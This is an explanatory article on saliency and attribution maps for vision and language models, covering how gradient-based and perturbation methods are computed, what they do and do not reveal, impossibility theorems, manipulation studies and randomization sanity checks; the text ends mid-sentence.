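# Saliency and attribution maps in vision and language models: what they locate and what they leave unexplained

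## What is a saliency or attribution map, and how is it computed?

A saliency map, also called an attribution map, gives a score to each pixel, region or word of an input. The score is meant to show how much that part mattered to one output of a machine-learning model. The map usually appears as a heatmap over the input, so if a model labels a photograph "dog", the dog's head might be shaded red.

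The models are neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training on examples sets the weights, the numbers that govern this arithmetic. There can be millions of weights, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them about why the network labelled a given photograph "dog". In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) worried that people who do not understand their networks can only improve them by trial and error. One of their remedies was occlusion, which covers part of the picture with a grey patch, runs the network again, and measures how far its confidence falls. Sliding the patch across the picture produces a map of these changes.

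Occlusion is easy to understand, but it requires running the network again for every patch. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, note that such methods can take hours on a single image and that the map depends on the patch size. In their example, only the larger patches brought out the main subject. Most of the methods below compute their scores from derivatives instead.

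### The class score and its gradient

An image classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list. Its input is a list of numbers x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the brightness of each pixel in each colour channel. The network computes a class score S(x) for each label and picks the label with the highest score. Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities, but researchers tend to compute maps from the raw score, because the probability of "dog" can also rise when the score for "cat" falls.

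The simplest classifier is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here wᵢ is how much the score rises when xᵢ increases by one unit, and b is a constant. A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, because a pixel's effect depends on all the others. The nearest substitute is the gradient, the list of derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ, each of which measures how fast the score changes when xᵢ alone changes slightly from its current value. Backpropagation, which engineers already use for training, computes all of these derivatives in one backward pass through the layers.

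Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned the gradient into a map by taking its size at each pixel:

Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. A pixel is bright on this map if a very small change to it would shift the score a lot. They expected bright pixels to lie on the object, and tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which asks for a box around the object. With five guesses allowed, boxes drawn from the maps failed on 46.4% of test images. The winner failed on 29.9%, but Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network only on image labels, without any object locations.

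### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient map answers a narrower question than many readers suppose. Ancona and colleagues show why with a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so an extra dollar in the second adds almost ten times as much to the predicted total. Suppose the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The model predicts $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. (The paper misprints the last figure as $1,000, which doesn't match its own total.) The second investment therefore ranks higher by sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the input changed, while the first ranks higher by contribution, which is how much of the output the input produced. Both rankings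 are correct, but a gradient map shows sensitivity, so it is a mistake to read it as a list of what produced the answer.

One way to get at contribution is to multiply the gradient by the input:

Gradient × input: xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

For the linear model this gives exactly $105,000 and $10,000. In photographs, however, a black pixel usually has the value zero, so its score is zero whatever the network does with it, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad*. The map will therefore never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier correctly finds the ball. The multiplication also makes maps look crisper, but some of that crispness may come from the photograph itself.

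Gradient times input does not solve a second problem, saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, which many networks apply after each layer, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, and so is gradient times input, although only x could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

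### Integrated Gradients

Their answer was to stop relying on the gradient at a single point. Integrated Gradients needs a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of evidence, such as an all-black image. The score of feature i is then

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂S(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The formula averages the gradient with respect to feature i along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the change in feature i. In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average is one half and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

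That last fact is an instance of completeness, the property that the scores always add up to S(x) − S(x′). A computer can only sample the path in a finite number of steps, but Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of that total. They advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is off.

For a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere on the path, so the formula reduces to wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), the weight times the input's difference from the baseline. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives this result with an extra factor of one half, which is an error because the scores would then add up to only half of the change in the output.

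The choice of baseline can change the scores greatly. In the example of the two investments, measuring from zero gives scores of $105,000 and $10,000, but measuring from the position of someone who already holds $100,000 in the first and nothing in the second gives $0 and $10,000. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness. In images, a black baseline again gives a black ball a score of zero, because its pixels don't change between the baseline and the image. Random noise is an alternative baseline, but *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) raises the possibility that no baseline suits all inputs.

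Sundararajan and colleagues based their choice of the straight path on properties that any attribution ought to have. For instance, two networks that compute the same function should get the same scores. They argued that among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line treats interchangeable features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offers new sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. Those axioms establish which method follows from which requirements, but not whether a user's question calls for those requirements.

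### SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivative jumps about over tiny distances, and they found it swinging widely between two images that no person could tell apart. SmoothGrad averages the jumps away:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + g₁) + … + M(x + gₙ)]

M is the map from any gradient method, and each g is a new sample of random noise. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies. On a linear model with the plain signed gradient, SmoothGrad changes nothing, because the gradient is w at every input. The evidence that the averaged maps are better was visual. There was no known right answer to compare them with, so Smilkov and colleagues looked at 200 random images and judged how coherent the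 maps seemed.

Guided Backpropagation tidies the map by altering the backward pass itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, proposed it as a way to picture the features that a network has learned. Write f for a unit's activation after its ReLU and R for the gradient signal that arrives at the unit from the layer above. The rule is

R passed down = R if f > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

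Ordinary backpropagation passes a signal back through a unit if the unit was active, while guided backpropagation also requires the signal to be positive. If an active unit receives a signal of −0.5, ordinary backpropagation passes back −0.5 and guided backpropagation passes back zero, which removes evidence against the class at each layer. The resulting maps are sharp, but Adebayo and colleagues later found that scrambling the network's weights barely changes them.

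Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, does not go all the way back to the pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and the responses of each filter form a feature map, a grid that roughly preserves where in the picture the response occurred. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps A¹, A², … of the last such layer and works out a weight for each:

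αₖ = average over the grid of ∂S/∂Aᵏ

Grad-CAM map = ReLU(α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …)

The weight αₖ measures how much the class score would rise if filter k responded more strongly. Suppose two filters have weights 2 and −1. In a cell where they respond with 3 and 4, the weighted sum is 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, so the cell is highlighted. In a cell where they respond with 1 and 4, the sum is −2, and the final ReLU sets the cell to zero. For the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid has 14 × 14 cells, and stretching it over the image produces a blurry map. For finer detail, they multiply this map by the Guided Backpropagation map and call the product Guided Grad-CAM.

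Each filter in the formula may respond to something different, such as fur or a round edge, and the sum combines their responses into one number per location.

### Relevance propagation, LIME and Shapley values

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the class score and passes it backward through the network. Each unit divides its share of the score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common version of this method equals gradient times input when ReLU is the network's only nonlinearity, even though the procedure looks quite different from the ones above.

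LIME computes scores without access to the network's internals. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance with some regions blanked out, and records the network's output on each. It then fits a simple model, often linear, to those results and uses that model's weights as the scores.

Shapley-value methods use a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. They switch features on one at a time, record how much the output changes at each step, and average each feature's effect over all possible orders. The exact calculation is infeasible for an image with 10,000 pixels, so practical versions use sampling or other approximations.

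These methods can disagree without any of them containing a mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, which rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole increase to x₁, the smaller number, while the Shapley rule attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method involves an implicit choice of this sort. To use a Shapley method, for example, one must define what it means for a feature to be absent. One can replace the feature with a reference value or average over the values it is likely to take given the other features, and the scores generally differ when features are correlated. Sarpong and Commey also cite a study by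 Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### From pixels to tokens

Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers called an embedding vector, and a gradient method returns a score for each number. Researchers usually combine these into one score per token by adding them or by taking their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. If a token's scores are 0.6, −0.5 and 0.1, the sum is 0.2 and the norm is about 0.79, so the same token can look faint on one map and prominent on the other. Summing keeps the sign and, with Integrated Gradients, completeness, while the norm loses both.

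The baseline is also stranger for text. Sundararajan and colleagues use the all-zero vector, which corresponds to no actual word. They defend it on the ground that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. (Attention weights, which many language models compute anyway, are a rival source of word scores.)

### What the maps were for

Simonyan and colleagues mostly wanted to locate the object in an image. With Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues hoped to do more. They thought explanations would expose the failures of weak models and help people place the right amount of trust in good ones. Where a model outplays people, as in chess or Go, they hoped its explanations could teach them. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested that Integrated Gradients could show a doctor which part of a retinal photograph led to a diagnosis. They also used the method to find odd associations in a text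 classifier. For example, the name "charles" made it more likely to classify a question as yes-or-no.

In an early success for attribution maps, Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to examine a classifier they had trained on pictures from an image search to tell doctors from nurses. It reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the model was labeling some female doctors as nurses and some male nurses as doctors. A count of the training pictures found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors, accuracy rose to 90%. The maps helped by directing attention to the head, but the researchers needed the pattern of mistakes and the count of training pictures to identify gender as the problem.

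That case depends on the distinction between localisation and feature content. Localisation means identifying where in the input the important evidence lies. Researchers also use the word for how well a map overlaps a region that people have marked. Feature content is what the model detected there, such as a colour, a texture, a shape or, in text, perhaps a grammatical role.

Explanations are also judged on faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what drives the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. A map can be very plausible without being faithful at all. Ancona and colleagues warned early on that people who judge maps by eye will favour the ones that match their own expectations. Selvaraju and colleagues tried to measure faithfulness by checking whether Grad-CAM agreed with occlusion about which patches mattered.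 The rank correlation with occlusion over 2,510 images was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, so Grad-CAM did better, but its agreement with occlusion was still weak.

A map can fail its reader in three ways, which the doctor-and-nurse classifier illustrates. The map might highlight the face when the model relied on a stethoscope. It might correctly highlight the face but not show whether the model used long hair, make-up or the shape of the jaw. Or a person might look at an accurate map and become convinced that the model uses facial expressions, which nothing in the map supports.

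## Why does a map of where not settle what the model detected?

An image might have only two pixels, a and b, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Model A computes a + b and model B computes 2ab. Both models output 2 when both pixels are fully bright.

Integrated Gradients with a black baseline follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where both pixels have the same brightness α. In model A, the derivative with respect to a is always 1, so a scores 1. In model B, the derivative is 2b, which equals 2α on this line, so a scores

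(1 − 0) × ∫₀¹ 2α dα = 1

By symmetry, b also scores 1 in both models. Shapley values give the same scores. In model A, each pixel adds 1 regardless of the order in which they switch on. In model B, the pixel that switches on first adds 0 and the other adds 2, so each pixel averages (0 + 2)/2 = 1 over the two possible orders.

Both models therefore get the map (1, 1), and both maps are complete, because the scores add up to 2 and both models output 0 on the black image. But if b goes dark, model A outputs 1 because it adds up brightness, while model B outputs 0 because it requires both pixels to be bright at once. The maps correctly show that both pixels matter in both models, but nobody could work out from them which model does what.

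The plain gradient does differ, at 1 for each pixel in model A and 2 for each pixel in model B. Rescaling each heatmap to its own brightest pixel removes even that difference.

### Where and what

The same gap appears in real photographs. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) examines a network that labelled a picture "Northern Flicker", a North American woodpecker. The attribution map highlighted the bird's head, in particular its black eye and a red stripe. The map did not show whether the network had responded to the colour of these parts, their shape or both, or how much they counted compared with the feathers. The maps also almost always highlighted the head or upper body, whichever bird was in the picture.

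Another of their examples is a network that guesses age from a face. Its attribution maps marked the eye region for a child, a young adult and a person over sixty. Using their own method, which traces the relevance of individual internal features, they concluded that the network had used large irises and round eyes for the child, and heavy wrinkles for the oldest face. This interpretation depends on their method and on the names they chose for the features. Even if it is wrong, the maps alone don't show what about the eyes the network used.

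Achtibat and colleagues distinguish a "where" question from a "what" question. Attribution maps address the "where" question for a single prediction. Other techniques visualize the features a network has learned in general, but don't show which of them mattered for a particular image. Achtibat and colleagues describe a map as a superposition of many internal processes, of which the viewer sees only the total. In the earlier Grad-CAM example with filter weights of 2 and −1, responses of 3 and 4 gave a cell the value 2, and responses of 1 and 0 would give it the same value.

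Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, had already complained that saliency maps leave out how the network uses the region they mark. She shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. She adds that maps tend to highlight edges, whatever the class, and that researchers often publish only the map for the correct label. A reader who sees only the husky map may take it as evidence that the network recognises huskies, although a network that was always wrong could produce the same map.

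One picture can't show how often this happens, and it supports two different criticisms. If the method merely traces edges, the flute map may show the evidence in the wrong place. If the dog's face affects both scores, perhaps by raising one and lowering the other, then both maps locate the evidence correctly but don't show what the model detected there. Rudin grants that maps can help find which parts of an image the classifier ignores.

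Doctors would face the same difficulty with heart traces. *Signal or noise?*, a study of attribution maps for electrocardiogram classifiers, gives the example of a highlighted T-wave, the bump that follows the main spike of each heartbeat. The network might have used the wave's height, its shape, or the QT interval, which ends with the T-wave, and a cardiologist would want to know which.

A region can matter to the model without containing any sign of what the model predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects results on suppressor variables, which have no statistical link to the target but can help a model, for instance by cancelling noise. Suppose haze brightens each scan by a different amount, and a model corrects for this by subtracting the brightness of an empty corner from that of a suspected tumour. Integrated Gradients, LIME and Shapley-value methods will generally give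 the corner a score. The score correctly reflects the model's use of the corner, but a radiologist would be wrong to conclude that the corner contains a sign of cancer.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that, for an important family of methods, even a careful reader cannot get the missing information from the scores without further assumptions about the model.

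They imagine a user who wants to know what the output does when one feature changes a little from its current value. The user has two hypotheses, for example that the output rises and that it falls, and must choose between them by looking only at the attributions. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity, in this setting, is the probability that the user rejects it when the second is true. Someone who ignores the map and flips a coin scores 0.5 on each, and someone who always rejects scores 0 and 1, so guessing always makes the two add up to 1. The main theorem is that for any method that is both complete and linear,

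specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Both numbers are for the model on which the user does worst. Some models are a sum of separate functions, each of a single feature. A method is linear in this sense if it gives each feature in such a model the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME.

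The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline reaches outside the range the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. Second, the class of possible models contains functions that behave near the input in whichever way the user is asking about and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption.

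A case with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Take the input x = 1, the baseline 0 and two models:

f(x) = x

h(x) = 3x − 4 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness the score is 1 in both cases. But at x = 1, f is rising with a slope of 1, while h is falling with a slope of −1, having peaked at 1.5 halfway along. If x were a loan applicant's income and a higher output made approval more likely, a slightly higher income would help the applicant under f and hurt them under h.

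For any two behaviours and any score, Bilodeau and colleagues show how to build a pair of models that behave in those two ways and both receive that score. Linearity lets them place the pair inside a model with many features without changing the score. As they acknowledge, any summary of a model loses something, so we would expect some models to share a map. Their result is stronger because it shows that there is always a pair that differs in exactly the respect the user is asking about.

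The same reasoning applies to scores of zero. Bilodeau and colleagues discuss a clinical trial analysis in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. Subtracting model B from model A gives a model, a + b − 2ab, that shows how this inference can fail. At (1, 1) it outputs 0. Whichever pixel switches on first adds 1 and the other then takes 1 away, so each pixel's contributions average to a Shapley value of zero. Integrated Gradients also gives both pixels zero. Yet switching off either pixel alone raises the output from 0 to 1. Rudin concedes that maps can show what the classifier ignores, but even that needs to be checked when the map comes from one of these methods.

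The theorem concerns how little a user can infer from the scores of an attribution method that satisfies both completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do. Sarpong and Commey's summary of it, as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, is therefore not quite accurate.

Bilodeau and colleagues address whether the worst case occurs in practice in two ways. First, for a simple family of models, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random from a bell curve, they prove that under certain baselines the score and the slope have opposite signs between a quarter and a half of the time. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For individual features, they asked whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it would, and whether the output was unusually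 sensitive to the feature. To get the true answers, they changed the feature by up to 10% of its range and ran the network again.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than chance on tabular data, but all the methods were close to chance on images. The image result is weaker evidence against heatmaps than it sounds, because each feature was a single pixel and people who look at heatmaps usually care about regions. The theorem extends to groups of features, but these experiments didn't test whether maps fail for regions.

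If the model is linear, all of the methods still recover its behaviour. If the user only wants to know about very small changes, the plain gradient is reliable, but complete and linear methods remain unreliable. For larger changes, the user can try them directly. In the two-pixel example, a single trial at (1, 0) separates model A from model B. Suppose that a network's output never changes faster than its input, and the question is whether a change of up to 0.05 in one feature can move the output by 0.01. Bilodeau and colleagues derive a formula showing that n random trials will detect such an effect with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five trials are enough for 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate that it takes about 20,000 trials to get above 90%.

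### When the map changes and the prediction does not

The reverse problem is that the map can change while the prediction stays the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built two networks that recognise handwritten digits. The first reads pixel values from 0 to 1. The second reads the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so the values run from −1 to 0. They adjusted the constants in the second network's first layer to cancel the shift, so the two networks have the same weights and give the same output for every digit.

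The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input did not. If the gradient at some pixel is 2, a white pixel scores 2 × 1 = 2 in the first network and 2 × 0 = 0 in the second, while a black pixel scores 2 × 0 = 0 in the first and 2 × (−1) = −2 in the second. The second map therefore highlights the background instead of the ink. Integrated Gradients also gave different maps when its baseline was zero, but identical ones when its baseline was the darkest value in the data.

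Kindermans and colleagues then replaced the uniform shift with a faint hand-drawn cat and again corrected for it inside the network. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, and Integrated Gradients with either baseline.

This result is less damaging to Integrated Gradients than it seems, because the two maps measure the digit against different backgrounds. Zero means black in the first network and white in the second. If one shifts the baseline along with the images, even when the shift contains the cat, the formula gives exactly the same scores as before. Kindermans and colleagues stress that the choice of reference determines the resulting attributions, and that correcting for the shift beforehand would have prevented the failure in many of the methods. Anyone would notice a cat in the map of a digit, so they worry more about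 sound and text, where a misleading baseline would be much harder to spot.

Other researchers changed the image instead of the network. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 correctly classified photographs and searched for tiny changes that would alter the map but not the label. In one case they moved the focus of the map from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the image as "trailer truck". Of their three main methods, Integrated Gradients was the hardest to manipulate.

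Random noise can change which pixels score highest, even without an attacker. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly shifted every pixel up or down by a barely visible amount, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average. The overall shape of the maps did not change substantially. Under ordinary noise, a map might therefore be reliable for finding a rough region, but not for ranking individual pixels.

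Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. Write g for the network's output, h for the map and t for the target map. They searched for an altered image x* that made the following quantity small:

‖h(x*) − t‖² + γ‖g(x*) − g(x)‖²

The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second keeps the output close to its original value, and γ sets the balance between them. They made a picture of a dog produce the map of a cat, and another picture produce a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". They tried six methods, including Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, on 100 images each, and the manipulation worked for all six. No classification changed, and the typical change in the output was about one thousandth.

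Their explanation is geometrical. The images that give the network the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it leaves the output unchanged but turns the gradient in a new direction. ReLU makes this worse because it has a kink at zero. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore recommend computing the map with a smoother function in its place:

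softplus(x) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βx))

A large β gives nearly the same function as ReLU, and a small β rounds off the kink. With β around 1, the manipulated images produced maps close to their original ones. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but took more computation. However, the map now describes a smoothed version of the network rather than the network that made the prediction.

### Scores that the decision ignores

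Most classifiers turn class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Only the differences between scores affect the result. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the image to every score therefore leaves every probability unchanged.

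Suppose a network scores a picture 3 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", which makes the probability of "dog" 88%. Now add ten times the brightness of the top-left pixel to both scores. The addition cancels out whatever the pixel's brightness, so the difference is still 2 and the probability is still 88%. But the gradient of the "dog" score at that pixel has gone up by 10, so the pixel may now dominate the map. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on a large image classifier. After a similar modification, Grad-CAM computed from the raw scores highlighted the upper left corner of the picture instead of the football, while Grad-CAM computed from the probabilities produced the same map as before.

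So the raw scores, which researchers usually prefer for their maps, have a problem of their own. The trick would not affect a map of the difference between the two scores, because anything added to both cancels out. It doesn't affect maps of the probabilities either, but Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, very rapid ripple to the function can disturb those maps too, because the ripple hardly changes the function's value but changes its slope a great deal.

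Raw-score gradients can be almost anything, yet they often fall on the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because an ordinary classifier's scores also form a rough model of what images of each class look like, which the gradients reflect. They trained one network to strengthen the effect and another to weaken it. The strengthened network gave clearer maps, and its gradients identified a standard network's unimportant pixels better than the standard network's own gradients did. The evidence comes from small images, and they don't explain why ordinary training would produce this effect. But if they are right, a map for "dog" can look sensible because it reflects what dogs generally look like, whether or not it reflects how the network tells dogs from cats.

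*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) contains a more general theorem. Real photographs occupy only a thin slice of all possible arrangements of pixels, and a gradient also depends on how the model behaves just outside that slice. For several gradient-based methods, it is therefore possible under mild conditions to build a second model that matches the first on all realistic data but produces nearly any chosen map. A company could in principle use such a model to hide its reliance on a sensitive attribute, and no test of accuracy on realistic data would reveal the manipulation.

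### Disagreement between methods and between models

Maps can also conflict without tampering. The study by Krishna and colleagues found weak agreement between methods. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting methods is correct is usually a mistake, because each is designed to meet different requirements. That is plausible for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, where neither way of dividing the credit is obviously wrong. It is less reassuring for someone who has to act on a single heatmap and never chose any requirements.

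Agreement between methods wouldn't settle what the model detected either. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on both a + b and 2ab, but their attributions don't distinguish the two models.

Maps also vary between models that do the same job. In *Signal or noise?*, networks that differed only in their random training seed all performed well, but the average correlation between their maps was only 0.52. It was 0.57 even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where one would expect few parts of the trace to matter. *Signal or noise?* treats this as a failure of consistency, on the principle that two networks which compute the same function should get the same map. But networks with similar accuracy can compute different functions, so the maps may differ because the networks rely on different parts of the trace.

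In that case each map could be faithful to its own network, and the mistake would be using any one of them to discover which parts of a heartbeat indicate disease. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) makes a similar formal argument about closely correlated features. If equally good models rank two such features in opposite orders, no single ranking that places one above the other can be faithful to every model.

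### Is the map right about a narrower question?

Ghorbani and colleagues themselves offer a good defence of attribution maps against much of this criticism. A gradient map measures how sensitive the output is at one exact input. If a small change to the image produces a very different map, then the sensitivity really has changed, so the network is fragile and the method is "doing what it is supposed to do". Likewise, Integrated Gradients correctly divides up the difference in output between an input and a baseline, for both a + b and 2ab. On this view, the failures come from people using the maps to answer other questions.

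*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that if the question determined the map, a change to the image that preserved the answers would also preserve the map. The manipulated images changed the map, so the paper concludes that two incompatible explanations must fit equally well. This argument is too quick for a gradient map, because the question there is about the slope, which Dombrowski and colleagues changed while keeping the output the same. The *Dead Salmons* paper describes the problem better when it warns against measuring one quantity and making a claim about another.

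The defence works well against the constant shift, where a matching baseline restores the map, and against the complaint that methods disagree. It also has mathematical support, since Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes.

It works less well against the random noise. If imperceptible noise causes other pixels to replace most of the top 1,000 in the ranking, then a precise ranking holds only for one exact array of numbers. A doctor who asks why a network called a scan malignant would expect the same answer if the scanner had added slightly different noise, so the map may be correct for that exact array without answering the doctor's question.

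A different problem is that softmax can cancel out part of a class's raw score before the network chooses a label. A map of the raw "dog" score may therefore be completely accurate about that score and still describe something that plays no role in the choice.

The defence also requires each method to measure a stated quantity, because otherwise nobody can check whether its map is right. Some methods don't meet this requirement. A gradient is a derivative, and Integrated Gradients divides a known total among the inputs. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals during the backward pass, so its result is in general neither the derivative of the class score nor a division of it.

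## Do the maps depend on what the model has learned?

Researchers can catch a bad attribution method without knowing what the right map would look like. If a map explains a trained network's answers, it should change when that network is replaced by an untrained one that can only guess. Adebayo and colleagues built two randomization tests on this idea, one that scrambles the network's weights and one that scrambles its training labels.

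"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" analyzes methods by their invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave a method's maps the same. A method is of no use for a task that depends on something to which it is invariant. Someone looking for faults in a network, for instance, needs maps that vary with the network's weights.

### Randomizing the weights

The main experiment used Inception v3, a large classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. Adebayo and colleagues computed maps for the trained network, then replaced the weights of its top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers and computed the maps again. Next they randomized the block of layers below it as well, and so on down to the layer that receives the pixels. This cascade took 17 stages and erased everything the network had learned. In a separate experiment, they randomized one layer at a time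 and kept the trained weights everywhere else, to see which layers each map depended on.

They repeated the tests on two smaller kinds of network that classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). One kind was convolutional, and in the other every unit connected to every unit in the next layer.

They compared the maps by eye and with four measures of similarity. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, one using the signed scores and the other their absolute values. Each ranks the pixels in both maps by score and compares the rankings, giving 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows. The fourth compares the directions of the edges in each part of the two maps. They used SSIM and the edge comparison only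 for photographs. As a check, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights disappeared. The Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely did, whichever layers were random.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's shape was still recognisable after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomised. The maps also remained similar to the originals by SSIM, the edge measure and the rank correlation of absolute values, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

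Some of these results need qualifying. Grad-CAM passed when judged by visible changes and rank correlation, but by SSIM its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two guided methods. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth. The claim that the guided methods' maps did not change at all is also too strong, because *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) reports a confirmed bug that affected the published maps of both methods when the early layers were random.

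### Randomizing the labels

For the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the digit and clothing pictures and trained new networks on them. A shuffled label has nothing to do with its picture, so a network can only memorize it. They trained each network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training pictures, but it did no better than chance on new ones. They then compared each network's maps with those of one trained on the true labels, using the same test pictures for both.

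In their medical example, someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, trains a network on those labels, and gets the same map as before. The map then can't have explained anything about how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

When the network was trained on random labels, the gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The Guided Backpropagation maps did change visibly in this test, but they still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero. Many scores changed sign in the Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps, but the digit was still easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues thought that an analyst judging these maps by eye could easily mistake them for legitimate explanations.

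### Why the eye and the statistic disagree

The disagreement over Integrated Gradients and gradient times input comes from the way the input enters their formulas. Suppose a bright pixel has a value of 0.9, a dark one has a value of 0.05, and the gradient is 2 at both. Gradient times input scores them 1.8 and 0.1. If randomizing the weights changes the gradient to −2 at both, the scores become −1.8 and −0.1. A heatmap of absolute values looks the same, because the bright pixel's score is still 18 times as large in magnitude, but in a signed ranking the bright pixel drops from first place to last.

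The same thing happens across a whole picture. Let x be a pixel's value, and let u and v be two random gradients at that pixel that average zero and are independent of x and of each other. The signed scores xu and xv are then uncorrelated. Their sizes are not, because

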